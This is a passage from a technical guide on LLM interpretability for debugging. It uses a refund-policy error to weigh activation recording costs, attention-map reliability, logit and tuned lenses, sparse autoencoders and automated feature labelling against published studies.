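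*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low overhead for recording. Its system copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and moves them to main memory in the background. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, this added 0.4–6.8% to the running time of large batch jobs and about 6% in live serving. NNsight added 21–71% in the batch tests. That is much less than the 154% above, probably in part because the baseline was ordinary Hugging Face code, which is slower than vLLM.

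The low figures apply only when a modest selection of signals is recorded. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 recording points, including attention maps, and processed prompts at full speed, running time rose by 575–726% because the GPU produced data faster than its connection to main memory could carry it. Their system can instead leave some requests out of the recording when the connection is overloaded. This avoids delaying customers but makes the log incomplete at the busiest times. If failures are more common under heavy load, the missing requests may be the ones the developer wants.

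There is less evidence for larger models. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) recorded activations at all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B across four 48 GB GPUs while the model generated about 20 tokens a second. They then applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into next-token scores as if it came from the last layer. Their main technique was to save only the activations during generation and compute the scores afterwards, so they never had to hold scores for the whole vocabulary for every layer at each step.

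They report a speedup of up to 41 times, measured on the 8-billion-parameter model against an older logit lens tool that reran the model for each layer. They don't report how fast the 70-billion-parameter model runs without recording, so the overhead of recording on that model is unknown. They also recorded only the newest token at each step. In the refund case, that would capture the residual stream at "within" but not at the "14" on the current policy page.

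The same setup can steer the model. At layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model, increasing the strength of a steering vector moved the model's multiple-choice answers steadily towards the target, while steering at earlier layers had much less effect. These results need checking, though, because Desai and colleagues also list steering results for layers 35 and 62 of the 8-billion-parameter model, which has only 32 layers.

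Blum and colleagues measured the overhead at this scale by running five sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-70B across four 80 GB GPUs, where the autoencoders took up 11.5 GB of memory on each. Switching them off raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the engine raised it by a further 20%. Lighter additions, such as steering or a probe (a small classifier that reads activations), reduced throughput by about 2% on average across four models of up to 123 billion parameters. The developer could also leave the heavier tools installed but inactive, since turning one off takes microseconds and leaves no measurable slowdown.

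### The storage sum

Even a recorder that cost no time would soon fill the disks. Consider a model with 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and 64 attention heads per layer, which are the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B. Each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The residual stream after every layer then needs

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3\text{ MB per token},$$

or about 13 GB for a chat of 10,000 tokens. For attention, each token has one weight for itself and one for every earlier token, which makes $10{,}000 \times 10{,}001 / 2$, or about 50 million, weights per head. The model has $80 \times 64 = 5{,}120$ heads, so the full maps take

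$$50{,}005{,}000 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \approx 512\text{ GB}.$$

A chat twice as long would need twice as much space for the residual stream but four times as much for attention. Smaller selections are far more manageable:

| Signal for one 10,000-token chat | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Token numbers, 4 bytes each | 40 kB |
| Top 20 log probabilities for a 500-token answer | 80 kB |
| Attention weights from one token, all heads | 102 MB |
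| Residual stream after one layer, all tokens | 164 MB |
| Residual stream after every layer, all tokens | 13 GB |
| Full attention maps | 512 GB |

A company with 1,000 such chats a day would produce 13 TB of residual streams and 512 TB of attention maps daily, nearly all from chats in which nothing went wrong. Goodfire needed about 33 TB to store one layer's compressed activations over 3 billion tokens.

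### What to log and what to recompute

For every chat, a developer can log the exact tokens, the log probabilities of the top candidates, the sampling settings, the model version, the harness log and the score from a probe, because these are all small. The developer can also save one layer's residual stream for a sample of chats. Complete activations and attention maps are practical to collect only on replay, when the developer reruns the model on the saved tokens of a chat that someone has reported as wrong.

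Because all the tokens in a replay are already known, the model can process them together, as it would a long prompt, instead of generating the answer again. This is much faster and involves no random sampling. Goodfire recorded one layer of its trillion-parameter model this way at 14,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs, fast enough to process a 10,000-token chat in less than a second. The developer can also save only the data they need, such as the attention weights from "within".

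However, a replay may not reproduce the original run's numbers exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests shared the batch, and on whether the model processed the tokens together or one at a time. A replay that needs full attention maps must also replace FlashAttention with slower code that rounds differently.

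Recording internal signals can change a model's output. Yu and colleagues found that most of their recording points left a small Qwen model's output identical to the last bit, but those for queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision. Recording at those points makes the GPU write out, and therefore round, a value it would otherwise have kept at higher precision.

These differences are usually tiny and unlikely to overturn a gap of 1.4 between "30" and "14". They matter more when two candidates are nearly tied, or in models that choose a few feed-forward blocks for each token, where a small change can select a different block. Larger mismatches usually have more ordinary causes, such as a model update or an edited policy page. The developer can check for all of these by comparing the replay's log probabilities with the logged ones. If the original gap was 1.40 and the replay gives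 1.39, the developer can reasonably study the replay. If the replay gives 0.3, something else has changed, and the developer should find out what before looking at any attention map.

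## What does an attention map show, and when does it mislead?

Suppose the replay matches the log, and the developer opens an attention map for the failed refund chat. In the grid for one head, each row is a position that collects information and each column is a position that supplies it. In the row for "within", the head gives 0.70 to the first token of the prompt, 0.20 to the current policy page and 0.10 to the outdated one. The developer can't conclude from this map that the head mostly ignored both pages, or even that it favoured the current one.

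### What a single weight means

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a weight of 0.20 shows that the head drew on the current page and how much it scaled the value vector. The map doesn't show what information the head got from there, because the weights depend on queries and keys, while the information is in the value vectors. The value vector at "14" could carry the number itself, or only the fact that a number of days appears there.

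The column labels can mislead too. A column labelled "14" refers to a position, and by the end of layer 20 the residual stream at that position has received 40 additions from attention and feed-forward layers. Much of the information a later head reads there may have come from other tokens. The map also can't show whether later layers used, ignored or cancelled the head's output.

A weight of zero supports a firmer conclusion, because it means the head took nothing directly from that position. But information from that position can still reach the head indirectly. An early head could copy "30" from the outdated page to a comma further on, and a later head could read it from there. The later head's map would show strong attention to the comma and none to the page.

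### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the habit of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights and treating them as the reason for a prediction. They mostly tested BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and keep a running state for each word. A single attention step weighted these states, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

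Their first experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on classifying posts as hockey or baseball. A simpler model that processed each word on its own reached about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's τ was lower because its state at one word can contain information about all the others.

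In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text, and often the prediction hardly changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. In one task, detecting diabetes from hospital notes, moving the attention did change the model's positive predictions, probably because a few words in such notes are strong evidence of diabetes.

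Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but not the second. They pointed out that a model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights from outside, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative doesn't make the original false. Alternatives are easy to find when a classifier reduces a review of about 179 tokens to a single number.

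They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news tasks this hardly affected performance (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so those tasks could not reveal much about attention in the first place.
- They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies anyway. It was fairly stable for film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes.
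- They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word separately. On the longer film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the new weights were usually poor guides for the simple classifier, which scored 0.700 with one such set on the same reviews.

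The third test is the best evidence for attention, since arbitrary weights would not have helped a different model. The fourth partly supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that it should give pause to anyone who expects attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction. They concluded that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Debugging requires a faithful one, and for that purpose the two papers disagree much less than their titles suggest.

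### Why those results don't settle the matter today

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads across 80 layers, which has both advantages and drawbacks for interpreting attention.

In some respects, a transformer's attention maps deserve less trust than those of the older classifiers. Those classifiers had a single set of attention weights between the words and the prediction, so a large weight at least plausibly mattered. In a transformer, one map covers a tiny part of the computation, and the residual stream carries information past every head. The mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed for their results also happens at every layer.

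The old criticism is weaker in other respects. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has far less room to give the same output with different attention than a model that answers yes or no. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a hint of this in the original data, where shuffling the weights disturbed question answering over news articles more than the other tasks. A support assistant could also hardly copy a number from a page if every head gave every token the same weight. So attention certainly matters in today's models, but we need evidence from transformers to tell whether the size of a particular weight shows how much that token mattered.

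### Attention sinks

The attention weight of 0.70 on the first token is normal, because that token usually acts as an attention sink. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) describes sinks that receive 30–40% of the attention from many other tokens.

Part of the reason is softmax, which forces the weights in each row to add to 1. If a sentence has no dates, a head that attends to dates still can't give every token zero weight. But it can keep its output close to zero by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is very short. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it.

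Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how models recognise that token. No token comes before the first one, so it can attend only to itself, and its attention output is a single value vector. Every other position averages several vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel. If all value vectors have length 1 and the average dot product between two of them is $r$, the expected squared length of the output is

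$$r + (1-r)\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where the $p_i$ are the attention weights. With $r = 0.2$, the first position gets a squared length of 1, while a position that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Real models show a milder version of this. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers then amplify the difference until the first position holds a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input. Heads throughout the rest of the model can find it easily.

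Many models put a special start token in front of the prompt, and whether the sink depends on that token varies by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 94% of heads gave the first position a weight above 0.3. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token, the share was still 89%, because the heads attended to whichever token came first. In Mistral-7B, removing it cut the share from 87% to 2%. Mistral was trained with a sliding window, in which tokens far enough into the text can't attend to the first one, so the model seems to have learned to rely on the start token itself.

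A developer could hide the first column and rescale the rest. In the refund case, this would leave 0.67 for the current page and 0.33 for the outdated one, so the head would still appear to favour the right page. Hiding every token that looks meaningless is also unsafe. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models*, found that strongly attended words such as "the" gather information from the preceding text and help with later predictions. The refund period could therefore reach the answer through strong attention to a "the" on the outdated page.

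### Counting what each token adds

The missing quantity is the value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply the attention weight by two further factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The vector $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head's last matrix has converted it to the width of the residual stream, and $o_i$ is the head's output, the weighted sum of these vectors. The second factor is the size of the value vector relative to the output. The third is their alignment, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contributions of all positions add to 1, and a negative contribution means the token's vector points at least partly against the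 output.

In the refund case, suppose each page is a single token and each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The value vectors are (−0.1, 0) for the first token, (4, 0) for the outdated page and (0.5, 1) for the current page. Multiplied by their attention weights, they become (−0.07, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.1, 0.2). The head's output is their sum, (0.43, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.474.

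| Source | Attention weight | Relative size | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.91 | −0.13 |
| Outdated page | 0.10 | 8.43 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Current page | 0.20 | 2.36 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Although the outdated page received the least attention, it contributed the most to the output because its value vector is 40 times as long as the first token's and points in almost the same direction as the output. A developer who relied on the attention map would have wrongly ruled out the page as the source of the error.

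Even so, 0.76 is a share of the head's output and doesn't measure the effect on the answer. Suppose each unit of the output's first number raises the gap between "30" and "14" by 1 logit and each unit of the second lowers it by 2. The outdated page then adds 0.40 to the gap, the current page subtracts 0.30 and the first token subtracts 0.07. The whole head adds only 0.03 to a total gap of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be the cause of the error, despite the striking table. Contributions within one head also add up to 1 even if the head writes almost nothing, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone have a second version that compares each value vector with the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

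They used this second version to test whether the measure identifies tokens that matter. In Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, they scored every token in every head, set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. With a good measure, predictions should get much worse when the top tokens are zeroed and only slightly worse when the bottom ones are. Contribution weights did best on both counts, followed by attention multiplied by the value vector's size and divided by the output's size, then attention multiplied by the value vector's size alone, and finally raw attention. Adding the alignment brought the largest improvement. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy for longer when they used contribution weights to choose which tokens to drop.

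These tests protected the sink tokens from removal. Without that protection, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse at once. The test scores a measure higher when removing its top tokens does more damage, so raw attention would have scored very well. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a distortion, since sinks carry little meaning. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know which page led to "30", but the ranking therefore applies only to tokens with content, not to everything the model needs to run. The texts were also at most 512 tokens long, much shorter than a typical support prompt.

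The first token's negative contribution in the example has a counterpart in real models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but accounted for only 0.142 of the contribution. (The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be a copying error.) The first token's value vectors tended to point away from those of other tokens, and when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's vectors towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They think the first token cancels the small, meaningless sum that builds up when a head gives a little weight to many tokens. For example, if the other tokens' values average +1 along some direction and the first token's value is −0.1, a head that gives the first token a weight of 0.91 outputs almost zero.

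For tokens after the first, attention alone explained about 45% of the variation in contributions, while attention and alignment together explained 83%. So the weights on ordinary tokens are informative but easy to read too much into. A developer who is already running a replay to record full attention maps should save the value vectors too.

### Does behaviour follow when attention moves?

If large attention weights make a token matter, changing those weights should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026). They thought function words and punctuation might help a model carry context across a clause, so they added a fixed bonus to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before softmax, in all heads and layers. The largest bonus raised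 average attention to these tokens by 16–24%.

The models' behaviour mostly didn't improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance from the relevant context. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved slightly when the relevant context was 10–30 tokens back and got slightly worse beyond 40, for a net effect near zero.

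This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The shift is also oddly small. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's share, before rescaling, by $e^2$, or about 7.4. For the total to rise by only a fifth, function words would already need about 80% of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with a large sink on the first token. Applying the same bonus to every head is also crude, since it could help in one head and do harm in another.

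A second argument in the same paper doesn't work. Dangal and Shakya measured how quickly average attention falls with distance and found that it falls more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B. OPT was much better at retrieving a fact from 80 tokens back (84% against 58.5%). This is what one would expect if attention mattered, since OPT's attention falls less steeply, but they present it as the opposite of what the attention curves would predict.

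In another, more suggestive experiment by Dangal and Shakya, inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words, by a factor of about four in GPT-2 at 80 tokens. They argue that a new comma adds a position where the model can collect information, while a bonus only redirects attention to existing positions. This fits what Wang and colleagues found about "the". However, the random words also went into random places, which may account for some of the difference.

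### A pattern that was just as common in successes

Some of the best evidence against inferring causes from an attention map comes from a failure that many users know. A model told not to use the word "Paris" may well use it anyway when asked for the capital of France. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 such prompts. When the model gave its most probable answer, it broke the rule in 624 of them.

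Attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" does not seem to explain the model's failures. The model did this in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so a prompt with this pattern was slightly less likely to fail than the average prompt (about 24% against 25%). The failures alone could suggest that naming the word led the model to use it. The first version of the paper classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes, and Rana added the comparison when correcting it.

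Comparing the forbidden word's probability with and without the instruction worked better. The instruction had raised that probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana also split the word's logit into contributions, as one can for "30" in the refund case. Among prompts where the forbidden word was the obvious answer, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 logits to it in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the last attention layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference at that layer came from the feed-forward network, which an attention map doesn't show. Rana advises developers to monitor probabilities instead of attention, which seems right for this failure, though the study covers only one model and one-word answers.

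An error detector can use attention weights that don't explain the errors, as long as the weights correlate reliably with them.

### What averaging over heads hides

Rana's attention figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, so they can't rule out that one head behaved differently in the failures. Dangal and Shakya averaged over both heads and layers, and they list the same limitation. Many other attention maps are also averages, because looking through a thousand separate maps would be tedious.

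Averaging attention across heads can hide one head that attends strongly to the outdated page. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one gives the page a weight of 0.60 while the other 31 give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.028, so the averaged map would look the same as for a layer in which every head gives the page 0.028. The first layer contains a head that may be copying the refund period, and the second probably doesn't. The averaged map also doesn't show how each head affects the answer. A head that makes "30" more likely and a head that makes "14" more likely can both attend to the outdated page, and their weights add up on the map even if their effects cancel.

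Averages over layers have the same problem. Removing the start token from Llama-3.2-1B cut the share of heads with a strong sink from 90% to 79%, but Peng and colleagues found that nearly all of the change was in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the share was about 91% with or without the token. The average alone makes this look like a moderate weakening throughout the model.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If a developer tests each one for a difference in attention between good and bad refund chats, with a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten will pass by chance. It's better to rank the heads by how much they add to the gap between "30" and "14", look at the maps of the top few, and check any pattern on chats that weren't used in the search.

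### Heads with a recognisable job

Some attention heads have functions that people can describe. Kadem and Zheng review studies that found heads linking a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", and a pronoun to the person it refers to, such as "her" to "lawyer". Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, in small transformers. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's score. If the prompt contains "refund within 14" and the model has just written "refund within", such a head would favour "14". If the prompt also includes the wrong policy page, which says "refund within 30", the head could just as easily favour "30".

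Besides studying the attention map, Elhage and colleagues examined what these heads' value and output matrices do to the token scores, which is how they could tell that the heads copy. Attention alone is a poor guide to which heads matter. In the studies that Kadem and Zheng review, heads that put large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads with lower average attention that picked out rare words proved essential. Researchers could also remove most heads without a disastrous loss of performance, partly because several heads can do the same job. A developer may therefore switch off a head that does copy "30" from the outdated page and still see the same answer.

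A sensible-looking map isn't much reassurance either. Kadem and Zheng stress that a pattern can match people's intuitions about language without driving the model's behaviour. Still, once a replay has produced the weights, looking at a few maps takes little effort and can suggest ideas that would be hard to get from the answer alone. If a head with a large effect on the gap attends to the outdated page in every failed chat, the developer can swap the two pages and rerun the chat to test whether the head simply attends to whichever page comes first. If its attention stays on the first page, which is now the current one, and the answer changes to "14", the order of the pages is the more likely cause.

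## What can be read from activations, and how far can the reading be trusted?

An attention map shows which positions a head drew on, but the information it copied from them is in the activations. After layer 18, the residual stream at "within" might begin 0.31, −1.07, 0.02 and continue for 4,093 more numbers. It presumably contains information about refunds, a number of days and perhaps which page is current, but no single entry corresponds to any of these. A developer has to translate the vector into tokens, labels or sentences, and each method adds its own errors.

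### Why single numbers say so little

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is superposition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others.

A stream of 4,096 numbers can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. But two random directions in that space have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the stream can hold far more features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap adds noise to measurements. If 100 features are active at strength 1, a measurement along the direction of an absent feature will typically be about $0.016 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.16$ instead of 0. That hardly matters for a strong feature, but it could hide a faint one, such as a weak signal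 that a policy has expired.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens, which reads next-token scores from a middle layer, avoids the question of what the directions mean. It takes that layer's residual stream and applies the two steps that the model normally applies only at the end, the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

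Applying the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after the last layer gives the model's real logits. The same method can work at earlier layers because every layer adds to the same stream, so a contribution towards "14" from layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it.

The training loss depends only on the final output, however, so early layers don't have to store information in the output's format. The logit lens often returns word fragments or unrelated tokens at these layers. If "14" doesn't appear in the lens's output at layer 5, the model may still have the number in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

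The tuned lens tries to correct this. Barez and colleagues describe it as learning a transform for each layer, usually a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens's probabilities at each layer match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible over a large collection of text.

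This makes early layers more readable, but a tuned lens predicts the model's final output, which isn't quite the same as showing what a layer has computed so far. For example, if the model nearly always outputs "30" after the words "refund within", the lens could learn to show "30" as soon as the stream contains the topic of refunds, even if no layer has yet produced a number. When the two lenses disagree about a layer, a developer should not base a diagnosis on either.

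### When "14" leads and "30" overtakes it

Suppose the logit lens gives these results for the failed refund chat:

| After layer | Top token | Score of "30" minus score of "14" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a word fragment | 0.0 |
| 12 | "a" | −0.2 |
| 18 | "14" | −0.9 |
| 24 | "30" | +0.5 |
| 32 | "30" | +1.4 |

The table shows that between layers 18 and 24, the additions to the stream raised the score for "30" relative to "14" by enough to reverse the gap. The rescaling can't have caused the reversal, because it divides both scores by the same number, which can shrink a gap but not change its sign. The table doesn't show that the model knew the right answer and then changed its mind.

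Several causes could produce this table. Heads in layers 19 to 24 may have copied "30" from the outdated page. The feed-forward networks in those layers may have promoted "30" out of a habit learned in training, or in response to something that a head copied from the outdated page ten layers earlier. Or perhaps nothing promoted "30", and a later layer cancelled an earlier push towards "14". Looking at the two scores separately would help test the last possibility, and splitting the change between attention and feed-forward layers would narrow down the others. Neither check would show whether the answer changes without the outdated page.

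The early lead of "14" may not mean much either, because fourteen days is a common period and the model might rank it first at layer 18 in any sentence about deadlines. To check this, the developer can rerun the chat with both policy pages removed. If "14" still leads at layer 18, the current page did not cause the lead.

A lens can also show only individual tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can't express a claim like "This policy expired in March," however clearly the residual stream represents it.

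### A dictionary with missing entries

A sparse autoencoder can represent such a concept, at least in principle, because the items in its dictionary are directions and not tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its two steps for an activation $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a vector and sets every negative result to zero. Each entry of the output, $f$, is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied turns 3,584 numbers from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 feature strengths. Typically fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active at once, which would be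 at most 163 here.

Training balances accuracy against the number of features in use. In the classic version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the total feature strength. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few dozen features.

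For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, 3 for "this is about refunds" and 0.2 for "this policy has expired", the dictionary has a feature for each, and the sparsity penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Leaving out the expiry feature adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the error, while including it at full strength adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ to the penalty. The solution with the lowest total leaves it out and also shrinks the refund feature from 3 to 2.75. The developer would see only the "refunds" feature active, and the faint expiry signal, which might have decided the answer, would be entirely in the reconstruction error.

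That error can be large. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing the real activation at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq extrapolated these figures from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that such conversions are difficult and that autoencoders may be useful anyway. The estimate is also two years old. Still, a debugger that lists features should also show how much of the activation the list leaves out.

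A concept may also have no feature in the dictionary, or have one that misses some cases. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked fine alone. In the refund case, a feature for refund periods could respond to every number of days except 14, and its inactivity on the current page would look like evidence that the model had ignored that page.

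### Who checks the labels?

A feature starts out as a numbered entry in a list, with no description of what it responds to. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers use language models to label them. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label. Another gets the label and tries to pick out the activating texts from a mix that includes random ones. A good score shows that the label separates the two groups, but language models do both the labelling and the checking, and there is no correct label to compare theirs with.

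Labels based only on a feature's strongest examples are known to be misleading. If the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly are all refund policies, the label will be "refund policies", though the feature may respond more weakly to delivery times, trial periods and library loans. The label could therefore be wrong for a failed chat in which the feature activates weakly. Kim and colleagues avoided this by showing their human readers five examples from each of four bands of activation strength for every feature.

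Their system, DECODE, helps people find out why an explanation is bad. Each feature came with labels from three language models and three automatic scores per label. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories, and a classifier extended each researcher's decisions to all 16,384:

| Diagnosis | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
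| Labels fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these counts, 84–89% of the failures came from features with no coherent pattern. Fixing those failures would require retraining the autoencoder, because better labels would not help.

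The totals are much less certain than they look. The researchers made the final diagnosis by hand for only 88, 85 and 106 features, and the classifier diagnosed the rest. To check the results, one of the paper's authors sorted 233 features into the five categories with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Measured against these labels, the hand diagnoses had macro-F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had scores of 0.23 to 0.29. Macro-F1 counts all categories equally, and a perfect score is 1. The 233 features were harder than average, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it was. But only 18–24% of the features diagnosed by hand had no coherent pattern, compared with 43–46% in the full totals. It seems fairly safe to conclude that incoherent features outnumber badly labelled ones, but not that they make up nearly half of the dictionary.

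DECODE compared automatic scoring with researchers' judgments. Fixed thresholds on the scores alone classified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and put only 10% in the right category, while the researchers correctly identified 67–87% of them. For a developer browsing features, a clear label with a good score is therefore weak evidence that the feature means anything.

Reading order also mattered. One researcher looked at the labels' shared wording before the example texts and later had to reverse three diagnoses. For one feature, the researcher read the summary "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in phrases like "citation omitted". The other two researchers read the examples first and did not have this problem. When debugging, it is better to read a feature's examples before its labels, and to look at weak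 examples as well as strong ones.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

Labels describe a feature's behaviour over many texts. Other methods are meant to describe one particular activation in words, which is closer to what a developer with one failed chat wants. Barez and colleagues cover two of these methods, Patchscopes and LatentQA. With Patchscopes, the developer copies the activation from "within" into a second prompt that asks for a description of whatever is at that position, and the language model itself continues the text. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, such as "Which refund period does this text treat as current?"

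A description in sentences can describe an expired policy or a conflict between two pages, which a lens can't. But a language model writes the description and can fill gaps with plausible text. If the activation contains only "refunds" and "some number of days", the description may still mention a 30-day policy from last January. A developer who already suspects the outdated page would find that detail convincing.

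Swapping the activations can expose some of these inventions. Suppose the describer mentions "30 days" for 90 of 100 failed refund chats. The developer then gives it activations from chats about delivery damage, where no time period came up, and asks the same question. If it still mentions "30 days" in 60 of 100 cases, most of the original answers could have come from the describer's tendencies or the wording of the question. Another useful check is to give an ordinary language model only the prompt and ask it the same question. If that model does just as well, the activation has added nothing.

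In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. This provides a check on the description, since a vague or false one should make the activation harder to rebuild. However, a description that only repeated the prompt would explain nothing about the error, yet it would allow an excellent reconstruction because the original model produced the activation from that prompt.

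### Scores that survive shuffling

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) challenge these readings more broadly in *LLMs Explain't*. They set out to study how language models represent abstraction, for instance that a Labradoodle is a dog, but concluded that the two established methods they tried produce convincing stories instead of explanations.

They first tested attention maps by shuffling the token embeddings, adding noise to the attention scores before softmax, and swapping positions. The maps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that the cosine similarity between each token's activation and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They argue that a column labelled "dog" in a later layer therefore no longer represents "dog", and that a map can't show a relation between two words.

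The paper gives no figures for either result. It doesn't report how many maps looked structured, what counted as "structured", or whether anyone judged the maps without knowing which were scrambled. The experiment fits with other evidence that people see sensible patterns in attention maps too easily, but it adds little to it.

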